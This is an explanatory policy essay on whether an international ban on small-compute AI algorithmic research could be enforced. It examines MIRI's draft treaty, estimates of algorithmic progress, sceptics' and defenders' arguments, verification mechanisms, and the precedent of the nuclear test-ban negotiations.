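# Can a ban on small-compute AI algorithmic research be enforced?

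## What a ban on small-compute research would have to stop

Developers train modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems by having a computer work through many examples and adjust billions of numerical settings until the system performs well. The system's capability depends on the computing power used in training (usually shortened to compute), the data, and the algorithms, which are the methods developers use to build, train and run the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, treats these inputs as the drivers of progress in frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose systems.

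Compute is the input to AI that governments could most easily control. Only a handful of factories make the advanced chips, which are expensive, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Proposals for an international halt to frontier AI therefore begin with a limit on compute. Some also ban algorithmic research, which improves the methods themselves rather than adding chips or data. That work is much harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a count in which about half of the innovations behind two large language models took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that the field uses as a unit of hardware. Small-compute research is research that needs no more than roughly 8 to 16 of these chips, and specialists disagree about whether governments could enforce a ban on it.

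No government appears to have such a ban in force. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the text in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and conceded that the political will for it did not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 still only outlines how the United States and China might come to adopt it, and Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between rival powers as a hypothetical.

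### How better algorithms replace chips

The substitution is easiest to follow on a graph. Put training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical, and models built by one method lie along a rising line. A better method moves the line to the left, so that a developer reaches the same height with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay of February 2026 by the researcher Anson Ho, explains progress in these terms. The size of the move is the method's compute-equivalent gain: the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same result. From it follows a quantity that researchers call effective compute:

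effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × training compute

Training compute here means the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. A method with a gain of 4 lets a run of 10^24 FLOP do what previously took 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

A legal limit on compute does not stop training methods from improving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which methods improve threefold each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 takes only about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors who monitored every 10,000-chip cluster in 2022 would have to monitor every 1,000-chip cluster by 2024. Hardware also improves, but more slowly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth in compute per dollar at about 1.5 times a year over six decades.

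Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes two ways algorithmic progress weakens limits on compute. Training runs under the legal limit become more capable, so the limit has to come down, and small, unmonitored clusters become large enough to train a dangerous system. If a single consumer graphics card could train such a system, Barnett argues, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use "enforcement breaking point" for the level of compute at which a given policy stops working. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months.

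### How fast the requirement falls

For a treaty, algorithmic progress means the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. For some years, the standard estimate was that this compute fell by a factor of three each year. That estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and others of language models from 2012 to 2023, and it covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk text. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds about the same rate using the prices companies charge for running models, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

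Other recent estimates are higher and vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates anything from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, depending on the family of models, with a central figure of about ninefold among models with the best methods of their time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a more direct method. For each level of capability, it tracks the smallest amount of compute with which anyone had reached that level and fits a line. The median slope is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is 60-fold. Scher, who did the analysis, expects about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Ho's best guess in the Epoch essay is tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. In late October 2026, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still found existing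 estimates an order of magnitude apart.

The estimates vary partly because they measure different things. The MIRI figure describes catch-up, the decline in the resources needed to match a result that somebody has already achieved. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. During a halt, distillation could help small projects approach the best existing models, but not surpass them. Ho also suspects that better data explains much of the progress that researchers have credited to algorithms. A ban that covered only algorithms in the narrow sense would still allow progress through better data.

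Any historical rate of progress is also hard to carry over to a world with a compute limit, because some methods are scale-dependent, meaning that their gain changes with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study led by Hans Gundlach, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it displaced. On Epoch AI's reading of the results, the transformer's efficiency gain was 6.3-fold in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. When the results are extrapolated to runs of about 10^22 FLOP, this one change of design accounts for 72 percent of the measured improvement (on a logarithmic scale). Much of the past decade's progress may therefore have come from running a few good methods on ever more chips, which is what a treaty would stop. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent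 Algorithms* calculates that in runs held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency doubles roughly every 13 months instead of every 8, and that nearly all of this slower improvement comes from the transformer.

That gives limited support to the hope that a compute limit could work on its own. The experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, but the conclusions extend to 10^23. The past may also be a poor guide to what researchers would do under a limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that the field found methods suited to large runs because everyone expected runs to grow, and that a lasting limit would shift effort towards methods that make small runs more useful. Nobody has measured the rate of progress under such a limit, because there has never been one. Progress would probably be slower than the historical rate at first, and how long it stayed slower would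 depend on whether someone found another method as good as the transformer.

### The thresholds and the sixteen-chip line

The draft treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, with a Coalition Technical Body to run inspections and update the rules. Article IV would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art when Scher and colleagues were writing, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to submit code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, which here means further training of models that already exist when the treaty begins.

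Article V requires any cluster with more than the capacity of 16 H100s to be in a declared facility, where inspectors can check what it is being used for. Smaller clusters do not have to be declared. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory owns.

The two sets of numbers fit together by a short piece of arithmetic. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and roughly twice as many on 8-bit numbers, a coarser format that also serves for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilisation, which they regard as realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then deliver

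16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

At that speed, the owner of an undeclared cluster could reach the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the prohibited threshold of 10^24. The post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is easier to break. Someone with the same sixteen chips, an undeclared cluster of legal size, could pass it in 73 days by starting from an existing open model.

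All of this assumes that methods do not improve. If they do, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP when the treaty begins will eventually take 10^22, and a two-year job on sixteen chips will take one week. The table shows how long that hundredfold reduction would take at some of the estimated rates of improvement.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Origin of the figure | Time until 10^24 FLOP becomes 10^22 |
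|---|---|---|
| about 1.9-fold | Forethought, runs held at 10^18 FLOP | about 7 years |
| 3-fold | the rate that Scher and colleagues use | about 4 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 2 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI, expected catch-up rate | about 18 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average for catch-up | just over 13 months |

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. Even at the slowest rate in the table, algorithmic progress would make the sixteen-chip threshold ineffective well before such a halt ended, so the draft would restrict the research itself.

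### What Articles VIII and IX ask of states

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they defend it on three grounds. First, steady improvement would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. Second, sudden jumps give less warning. By the 2024 estimate, the transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, about two years of progress at once. Third, an approach outside deep learning, the family of techniques behind all current frontier systems, might need far less hardware from the start.

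Article VIII defines restricted research to include improvements in training general-purpose AI that would "significantly" raise capability towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the compute required. It also includes better AI chips, better ways of making them, and distributed training methods that would let a project avoid monitored facilities. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities.

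The draft divides restricted research into two classes, controlled and banned. Controlled research may continue, but the state must monitor it and open it to review by the Technical Body's Research Controls division. Banned research may not take place, and states must not support it by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. The article leaves the Research Controls division to decide which topics belong in each class, subject to a veto by the United States or China. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body can reclassify topics immediately for up to thirty days.

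The adverbs in the definition matter for small-compute work. A method that saves 5 percent of training compute is hardly dramatic, yet fifteen such methods together would cut compute by about half. The commentary that accompanies Article VIII goes further than the article and calls for a ban on all research that might make AI more efficient to train. A sister version of the treaty, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also goes further. It restricts any improvement in capability or efficiency, as well as all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. The article's narrower wording spares more harmless science but allows small gains to accumulate. Preventing that with the broader wording would require policing a large part of computer science.

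Article IX sets out what each state must do about restricted research. A domestic agency would keep in touch with researchers whose work is close to being restricted, so that they know what the restrictions cover. It would impose penalties heavy enough to deter violations, and set up a secure channel so that people who discover a restricted result by accident can report it without spreading it. To reassure states about each other's compliance, the article adds international checks such as interviews with researchers, monitoring of their employment and resident auditors in high-risk organisations.

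### From an idea to a large model

The transformer shows where such powers could have applied, had they existed at the time. It began as an idea among a few researchers at Google, who published it in 2017. The model would weigh all the words of a passage against one another at once, whereas the LSTM read them in order. While it was only an idea, an enforcer could have inspected only the researchers and their notes. The enforcer could have discouraged the work by cutting its funding and making it a crime, and could have asked the researchers what they were doing.

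The first tests need very little hardware. On the draft's assumptions, one H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. A single run at the size where the transformer already showed its 6.3-fold advantage would therefore take about a second, and a run of 3 × 10^16 FLOP would take half a minute. Real experiments use chips less efficiently and involve many runs. Still, the monitored threshold is ten million times the compute of the smaller run, and no rule about chips would alert an inspector to such a test.

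Researchers follow small experiments with a larger test because, according to practitioners Scher cites, many ideas that look good in small experiments disappoint at scale. The larger the test, the more compute it needs and the easier it is to detect. A week on sixteen undeclared H100s provides 10^22 FLOP, ten thousand times the compute of the largest runs in Gundlach's study. Only a researcher who needs more than that, or needs it sooner, has to use a declared cluster and submit code for approval.

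A ban would also have to stop publication. After the Google team described the transformer in an open paper, any competent group could build one. Article VIII would make publishing banned work an offence, and a state could act against journals, conferences and code-sharing sites as well as authors. However, companies sometimes build before they publish, and some never publish.

The last point of control is the use of a technique in a large model. Inspectors can see the most at this point, because the draft allows training runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list. An unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence that someone had done banned research. If DeepSeek had submitted its training code to inspectors, they would have found its efficiency techniques, including a version of the transformer's word-comparison step that needs less compute. But inspectors would not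 receive the code of a covert project that trains on hidden chips.

### Deterring, detecting and containing

Enforcement therefore involves three separate jobs: deterring researchers and their backers from starting banned research, detecting it early enough to act, and containing any results so they don't reach people who would use them. A ban can fail at one job and still succeed at another. For example, a law that persuades nearly every researcher to change fields has achieved much of its purpose, even if inspectors never find the few who continue.

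How hard each job is depends on who is breaking the rules, and Scher considers three sorts of violator. The most formidable is a state running a secret project, with skilled security services and perhaps hidden data centres. Domestic penalties are useless here because the government that should impose them is the offender. That leaves the threat of action by other states, which depends on their finding out about the project. The draft allows them to impose sanctions and, as a last resort, to strike the facilities. Barnett also points out that governments may refuse inspectors access to classified programmes whether or not they are breaking the rules, so rivals can't tell from a refusal whether there is a violation.

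An established AI company, by contrast, is easy to find and has assets and a lawful business to lose, so penalties should deter it. But it employs many of the people best able to advance frontier AI, and under the draft it could keep running its existing models for customers. An on-site auditor would have to distinguish permitted engineering from banned research when the same staff do both in the same code.

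Rogue academics and small groups have the fewest resources. Scher expects them to progress slowly, if at all, unless they find a new paradigm. But sixteen undeclared chips might be enough for them, and some would act from conviction and care little about going to prison or losing their careers. Many would want to publish. An enforcer would then detect the violation by reading the paper, but by that point the method would be hardest to contain.

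## The case that a ban cannot be enforced

People were arguing about whether governments could stop dangerous research long before today's AI systems. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for "relinquishment" in *Wired* (2000). He wanted humanity to limit its pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because he thought the resulting technologies would be too dangerous. Later that year, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that giving up whole fields was untenable, though he accepted narrow prohibitions, such as one on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. The law professor John McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, argued against relinquishing AI in particular because rival states would not forgo a military advantage, and even within one state it would be very hard to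 stop individuals from doing the research. He wanted the United States to fund AI designed to be harmless instead.

The dispute returned in 2023, after more than 1,000 signatories asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett (not Peter Barnett of MIRI, who wrote *The Closing Window*) both considered what it would take to make such a pause last. Matthew Barnett thought lasting restrictions were quite possible politically. He put the chance at 10 to 50 percent that society would hold back advanced AI by more than a decade, with no fixed end date, but he doubted whether anyone could sustain this without a police state. In 2026 Adam Scholl argued that a ban on AI data centres would gain valuable time, but would probably not prevent superintelligence indefinitely. Two of the arguments below come from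 Joy and Scholl, who both favour restrictions.

### Little for an inspector to find

Producing material for a nuclear weapon takes large industrial plants and a long supply chain, and inspectors can look for both, although laser enrichment might one day shrink the plants. Joy's essay in Wired mentions other advantages that nuclear inspectors had: they could measure radioactivity, bomb tests were hard to hide, and military work could stay in national laboratories. By contrast, improving a training method takes a programmer, some mathematics and a computer, and the first tests can run on a single chip.

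A banned experiment leaves the same traces on chips as a legal one. Joy thought that verifying a ban is as hard as telling forbidden activity from legitimate activity, which is difficult in algorithmic research. Under the draft treaty, a hospital laboratory could lawfully train a model to read scans. The same staff could use the same chips for an afternoon to run a banned comparison of two ways of training a general-purpose model. An inspector who found the chips would still have to read the code and understand what it was for.

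Joy also observed that the last step in building the atomic bomb was large and hard, and warned that later technologies might have no such step. Frontier AI still has one, because someone has to train the large model, so an enforcer who misses a discovery may still notice its use. Matthew Barnett argues that this step will shrink. From an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, he reasoned that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with only about 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's upper limit. That much computing cost around $1 million in 2023, and the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. He calculated that if a ban on chip technology made hardware eleven times as expensive, continued progress could cancel the increase in about a decade.

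Scholl goes further and thinks it is probably possible in principle to train a superintelligence on a laptop. The brain offers some support, since it runs on about 12 watts. But evolution had already produced much of what the brain needs and stored it in the genome, as someone replying to Scholl pointed out, whereas a developer starts from random settings. The brain is therefore good evidence that a small device can run human-level intelligence, but much weaker evidence about how little hardware is enough to train it. This makes the footprint argument strong for the discovery of methods, though it still rests on a forecast when applied to their use in large models.

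### A method cannot be recalled

Joy wrote in Wired that once ideas "are out, they are out." Unlike uranium or plutonium, they need no mining or refining, and anyone can copy them freely. A government that finds an illegal data centre can shut it down and seize the chips, but if a hundred people have already read an illegal method, punishing its author won't make them forget it.

Joy took this as a reason to act before anyone made the discoveries. To a sceptic, it shows how high a standard a ban would have to meet. If inspectors uncover a secret enrichment plant after two years, the state can still give up the uranium, but uncovering a secret research group after two years succeeds only if its results have not spread. Results that have spread cannot be taken back, and the next violator can start from them. A ban on publishing would by itself only delay the spread.

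The argument applies only to methods that have been made public. If only five people in one laboratory know a method, how far it spreads depends on whether they publish it and how much a written description leaves out. Losing control of a discovery as important as the transformer would also matter far more than losing control of one that gives a 5 percent saving.

Kurzweil's answer to irreversibility was instead to build defences. Nobody can recall a computer virus once it has spread, but he estimated that the damage from viruses was less than 0.1 percent of the benefit people get from computers and networks, because protective software had kept pace. This does not help supporters of a halt much, because they want one precisely because they expect no adequate defence against superintelligence to exist in time.

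### Many projects and one success

Kurzweil thought nobody could abandon nanotechnology because it had no central programme to close, only "myriad projects" that were making things smaller for different purposes. Algorithmic research is similarly scattered, and the rewards for continuing it are large. Matthew Barnett compared states under a ban to tax havens. Governments share an interest in taxing capital, but any one country gains by undercutting the rest, and repeated international efforts have not ended the practice. A country that defied an AI ban could expect to gain far more. The comparison is imperfect because tax havens operate openly, while a state that openly hosted banned research would face sanctions under the draft treaty and perhaps military strikes. It fits better when a government quietly tolerates the research.

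The pool of violators is larger still because being too optimistic about superintelligence is enough to make someone want to build it. In the exchange that Scholl began, one contributor compared this with releasing a pandemic, which few people are malicious or deluded enough to want.

The enforcer has to stop all of these projects, and the violators need only one to succeed. Suppose there are N secret projects, and inspectors catch each one with probability p before it produces anything. If the outcomes are independent, then

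chance of catching all of them = p^N.

If fifty projects each have a 95 percent chance of being caught, the chance of catching all of them is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. An agency with that catch rate would outperform almost any police force, but it would miss at least one project 92 percent of the time. With only fourteen projects, it would still be more likely than not to miss one. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all fifty, inspectors would need a 99.8 percent chance of catching each one.

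The calculation is correct, but it fits real projects poorly, partly because they would not be independent. They would hire from the same small profession and buy from the same suppliers, so one arrest could expose several other projects. For example, inspectors might have a source of evidence that works nine times in ten. When it works, they catch 99.9 percent of projects, and when it fails, they catch only 51 percent. The average catch rate is still 95 percent, but the chance of catching all fifty projects rises to about 86 percent. When the source fails, however, about 25 projects escape together. A leaked account of the inspectors' methods could cause such a failure.

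The projects would also differ in ability. Academics or enthusiasts with little chance of finding anything important might run most of the fifty. If only two projects could produce a dangerous result, inspectors would need to stop only those two. If those two are run by companies that inspectors catch 95 percent of the time, the chance of stopping both is 90 percent. If they are state programmes that inspectors catch half the time, it is 25 percent. The second case is more worrying because the violators with the most talent and hardware also tend to be the best at hiding.

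The p^N formula also treats every escape as a disaster. Let q be the probability that a project which escapes goes on to cause one. The chance of avoiding disaster is then

[1 − (1 − p) × q]^N.

The table gives the result for fifty independent projects and a catch rate of 95 percent.

| Chance that an escaped project leads to disaster (q) | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 8 percent |
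| 50 percent | 28 percent |
| 10 percent | 78 percent |
| 1 percent | 98 percent |

The calculation depends most on q, and nobody knows its value. A method found on sixteen chips harms nobody until someone uses it to train a powerful model, which at present usually takes much more hardware. For a small group working in secret, q may therefore be low. It rises sharply if the group publishes, because every well-equipped developer can then use the method. The many-projects argument is strong largely because nobody can withdraw a method once it is published.

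A halt lasting decades would be harder to enforce because new projects could keep starting. With q at 10 percent, the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 78 percent after fifty projects to 37 percent after two hundred. Deterrence helps the enforcer by reducing the number of projects. Under the simple formula, an enforcer who deters forty of the fifty projects and has a 95 percent chance of catching each of the rest has a 60 percent chance of catching them all. Without deterrence, the enforcer would need a 99 percent chance of catching each project to do as well.

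But deterrence also changes who continues the research. Kurzweil warned that abandoning a broad field would drive it underground and give terrorists and other irresponsible people a monopoly of deadly expertise. McGinnis made a similar argument about countries, saying that regulating AI research would empower "the worst nations on earth". This is less alarming when the violators are individuals, if the people who obey the law take most of the skill and money with them. The objection is serious when the violator is a capable state, which can order its scientists to continue while its rivals stop.

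### Watching everyone who could do the work

To catch nearly every project, an enforcer would have to watch a great many people. Matthew Barnett concluded that, because algorithmic progress comes mostly from small efforts, halting it would take an unprecedented global monitoring apparatus and a police force to suppress what people ordinarily consider free speech. He illustrated the extreme with the "freedom tag", a device imagined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Everyone would wear one around the neck, and its cameras and microphones would stream constantly to computers that look for suspicious behaviour. Officers at monitoring stations would then decide whether to intervene.

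Belrose thought that a global government strong enough to enforce a long ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe in itself. Matthew Barnett added that the harm could outlast the ban. He expected habits formed under a surveillance state to persist, much as people in the former East Germany still vote differently from those in the west decades after reunification.

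Democracies might never agree to the monitoring a ban would require. Even Joy, who thought verification was solvable, predicted in Wired that it would meet strong resistance because of the loss of privacy and freedom of action. An authoritarian government could impose the monitoring more easily, and could then use it against its opponents. Its surveillance also would not reassure other countries, since that government might itself be hiding a project.

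A commenter on *Deconfusing Pauses*, an essay about slowing AI and long moratoriums, argues that advanced AI becomes steadily easier to build as long as science and technology keep advancing. On this view, an indefinite moratorium has to either stop technological progress in general or place all people and all computers under constant surveillance. The commenter regards either outcome as an existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity would lose most of its potential.

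The dilemma holds only once dangerous AI is within reach of ordinary people with ordinary computers. Until then, an enforcer can concentrate on the much smaller number of people who have both the expertise and a cluster of advanced chips. Interviewing several thousand specialists would be intrusive, but far less so than the freedom tag. One of Scholl's critics similarly argued that governments could stop research into better algorithms before a laptop was enough for dangerous AI. As a reply to the sceptics this is partly circular, because they deny that governments can stop that research. The critic did offer a reason for thinking otherwise, putting about 85 percent on the claim that cutting off industrial-scale investment would be enough and that independent researchers would not reach the laptop threshold soon.

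Much therefore depends on how long the ban has to last. Matthew Barnett predicted a police state only for a pause of more than a few decades, and he was uncertain even about that. Scholl thought that controls about as intrusive as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, might seriously slow AI, though not prevent superintelligence indefinitely. A less hopeful participant in the same exchange guessed that, if research into algorithms continues, developers would need only 10 to 15 years to surpass today's frontier models on hardware too modest to count as a data centre. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference. If so, sceptics would have to show that a ban would fail within the first decade or so, not just that it would fail eventually.

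## The case that a ban can be enforced well enough

Defenders of a research ban expect it to slow algorithmic progress, mainly by reducing the number of researchers and their funding, but do not claim that it would stop everyone. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, presents this case to general readers. Some researchers would continue illegally, but they would get less done than they do now as well-paid employees.

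### Most researchers would stop

Most people avoid breaking the law when the consequences are real, and Scher and colleagues expect the same of AI researchers, most of whom want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They suggest that states begin with funding and publication. A company that paid for banned work would risk prosecution, so it would move its staff to something legal. A university would turn down grants for the work, and a young researcher could not build a career on it. Researchers would still need an income, even though the first test of an idea may need only a few chips.

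People who continued the research would lose their colleagues as well as their salaries. They could not present results at a conference or ask an expert they didn't know to check a proof. The isolation would hinder them less at first, because they would still have everything published before the ban, and more as the years passed.

Defenders also argue that few people can advance the frontier, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could pay many of them to do other work, as the United States did with former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. The small number of researchers would also make it harder for a state to cheat. Barnett notes that a government might struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

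But respect for the law doesn't restrain a researcher who moves to a country outside the agreement, where the work is legal. Barnett warns that such moves would undermine any system for tracking researchers. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk about the draft treaty, Scher suggested adapting the methods that governments use to stop intelligence and military staff from defecting. Those methods are much more coercive than relying on people's wish to stay employed. Much of the field now admires people who make AI more capable, so a government that banned the work without persuading researchers of the danger would have to rely more on fear of punishment.

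In June 2026 Scher estimated the combined effect. He expects total effort on frontier AI research to fall to about 1 to 10 percent of its level before the agreement, as researchers fear prison and stigma and investors withdraw. He calls the estimate informal and speculative, and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced. It is not based on data, and the draft treaty does not specify the penalties.

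### How much time a smaller field would buy

A fall in effort does not translate directly into a delay. The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast by Scher, and it asks how long a reduced field would take to cut compute requirements tenfold:

years needed = (ln 10 / ln g) × (1 / s^a)

Here g is the yearly efficiency gain at full effort, s is the share of effort that remains, and a describes how strongly the speed of progress depends on effort. If a is 1, speed is proportional to effort, so a tenth of the effort gives a tenth of the speed. If a is ½, speed varies with the square root of effort, so a tenth of the effort gives about a third of the speed.

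At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues use, a field at full strength takes about 2.1 years to achieve a tenfold gain. If the rate of progress scales with the square root of research effort, a field at 10 percent effort takes 6.6 years and a field at 1 percent takes 21.

| Yearly gain at full effort | Full effort | 10% effort, square root | 1% effort, square root | 10% effort, proportional | 1% effort, proportional |
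|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.6 years | 21 years | 21 years | 210 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3.2 years | 10 years | 10 years | 100 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.8 years | 5.6 years | 5.6 years | 56 years |

The square root is an assumption, and it is reasonable if researchers often duplicate one another's work and a shrinking field drops its least promising projects first. Proportional returns would fit better if progress depends on many people trying many things. The 60-fold row is probably too pessimistic for a long halt, because that rate describes catching up with existing models.

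Whether these delays are long enough depends on how long the halt needs to last. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. A hundredfold gain, enough to close the gap between their two training thresholds, takes twice as long as a tenfold gain. If algorithmic efficiency would otherwise improve threefold a year, and progress scales with the square root of research effort, a hundredfold gain would take about 13 years at 10 percent of normal effort and 42 years at 1 percent. So a ban at the weak end of Scher's range could protect a short halt, but a halt lasting decades would need a ban near the strong end or slower baseline progress.

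The calculation treats all researchers as equally good, which could make it badly wrong. If the tenth who continue had been doing half of the field's useful work, the tenfold gain would take about 3 years instead of 6.6. A state that chose its own team would try to pick such productive researchers. Private researchers who continue might instead be less able than average, since the most able have the best legal alternatives and are the easiest for inspectors to recognise.

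Average rates also don't show sudden jumps. Another discovery as large as the transformer would provide most of a tenfold gain at once, and a small group might make it in the first year or never. But the calculation also leaves out the loss of large clusters, which would make it harder for the remaining researchers to learn which of their ideas work at scale. It also assumes that people do the research, so AI systems that could replace them would change the result.

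### The risk of arrest and the length of the sentence

Scher's estimate depends on what potential violators believe will happen to them. Scher cites the criminologist Daniel Nagin on why people and companies obey the law. Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the likelihood of arrest deters crime more reliably than the severity of the punishment. If Nagin is right, a one-in-two chance of two years in prison should deter more people than a one-in-ten chance of ten years, even though the average sentence is one year in both cases.

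The commentary on the draft treaty says that penalties for banned research may need to be severe, but long sentences would do little to make up for a low risk of arrest, and inspectors may have no reliable way to find a project that uses only sixteen chips. The risk would have to come from colleagues who report a project or from undercover police. A company running a banned project would need dozens of employees to keep quiet, while two friends working at home would run a much smaller risk of being reported. Scher's list of mechanisms includes sting operations, in which police pose as recruiters for a secret project or as customers for its chips. Even a few stings might deter people who never met an undercover officer, because they could no longer trust an offer to join a project.

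Most evidence on deterrence comes from ordinary crime and may not apply to a researcher who is convinced that superintelligence will save the world, or who would accept human extinction for the sake of progress. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website reports that some prominent scientists and executives have expressed the second view. The threat of prison might not deter such a person, but an early arrest would still end the research. Enforcers therefore have to stop committed violators' work directly, and the best hope is that these violators are few and have little help.

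### Scher's twenty-eight mechanisms

Scher's June 2026 catalogue lists 28 ways to check compliance or make violations harder. He sorts them into four groups and ranks those in each group by informally weighing their benefits against their drawbacks. A "high-risk organisation" is one that could easily do banned research, such as a company that used to train frontier models and now only serves them to customers.

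| Target | Number | Ranked first | Others in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, lie detection, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | AI-assisted review of code | Resident auditors, advance registration of research plans, signed statements by employees |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Monitoring of what people ask AI models to do, lists of approved models |
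| Non-proliferation | 3 | Preventing the development of AI systems able to do AI research | Keeping such systems, and today's algorithms and data, from spreading |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and traditional intelligence work would probably be most effective against covert projects. MIRI calls whistleblower protection "low-hanging fruit" because it needs no new technology. For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated checks, which could scan all the code a company writes and pass only suspicious cases to a human inspector. He also sees value in reviewing training runs, since a covert project with a small hidden cluster would be tempted to train its final model on a large declared one.

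Some of the cheaper measures are meant to prevent honest mistakes as much as cheating. If researchers had to register their plans in advance, few could break the rules by accident, and those who did prohibited work anyway would find it hard to claim ignorance. Statements signed by at least five employees from different divisions would cost little, but Scher expects them to fail against a highly competent violator.

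Seventeen of the 28 mechanisms, those in the second and third groups, work only on organisations and chips that inspectors already know about. They can still help against hidden projects by closing off the easier ways to cheat. If a company uses automated code review, an employee who wants to continue banned work has to do it elsewhere, on other chips and without telling colleagues. Each of these steps takes time and creates another chance of exposure.

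The remaining eight mechanisms directly target covert projects, and they vary in strength. In one, world leaders would declare that taking part is a serious offence, which might discourage people but would not help find them. Scher includes lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they work as a screening tool, because he thinks even a weak signal can prompt an investigation. He considers search warrants more promising because research is difficult and researchers tend to write things down. But he also thinks intelligence agencies would find AI research harder to detect than earlier secret weapons programmes, because its only conspicuous physical inputs are chips and data centres, and it needs few of them.

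In his 2025 talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described the list of methods as a "kitchen sink" approach. At the end of the later paper, he is still uncertain how easy verification would be. The paper names secret data centres as the hardest problem and gives no estimate of how many covert projects the combined mechanisms would catch. The missing estimate is a large gap in the defenders' case because his forecast of a 90 to 99 percent fall in effort depends on credible enforcement.

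### How much cheating governments could accept

Even a good estimate of the catch rate would not show whether that rate was high enough. Negotiators faced this problem when they tried to ban nuclear tests. Experts reached technical agreement in 1958, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks in Geneva that October. According to the National Academies, the negotiators soon found that they disagreed widely about how a control system would operate and how inspectors would investigate unidentified events.

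Underground tests were hard to verify because seismic stations could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake. Kennedy (1962), in his *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection*, therefore asked for an international body that could make a "limited number" of on-site inspections. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of the American records, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that three a year would be enough and that more would amount to spying. In December 1962 he accepted what he took to be an American offer of two to four, but the American negotiator insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten. By early 1963 the gap had narrowed, with the Soviets offering three and the Americans asking for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the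 Negative*, points out that neither came from a seismologist.

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet offer of inspections, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, leaving underground tests legal. The AI equivalent would be a treaty that limits large training runs and leaves small-compute research alone. That compromise would be less stable, because better algorithms would steadily weaken the limit on training runs, whereas underground tests did not make atmospheric tests easier to hide.

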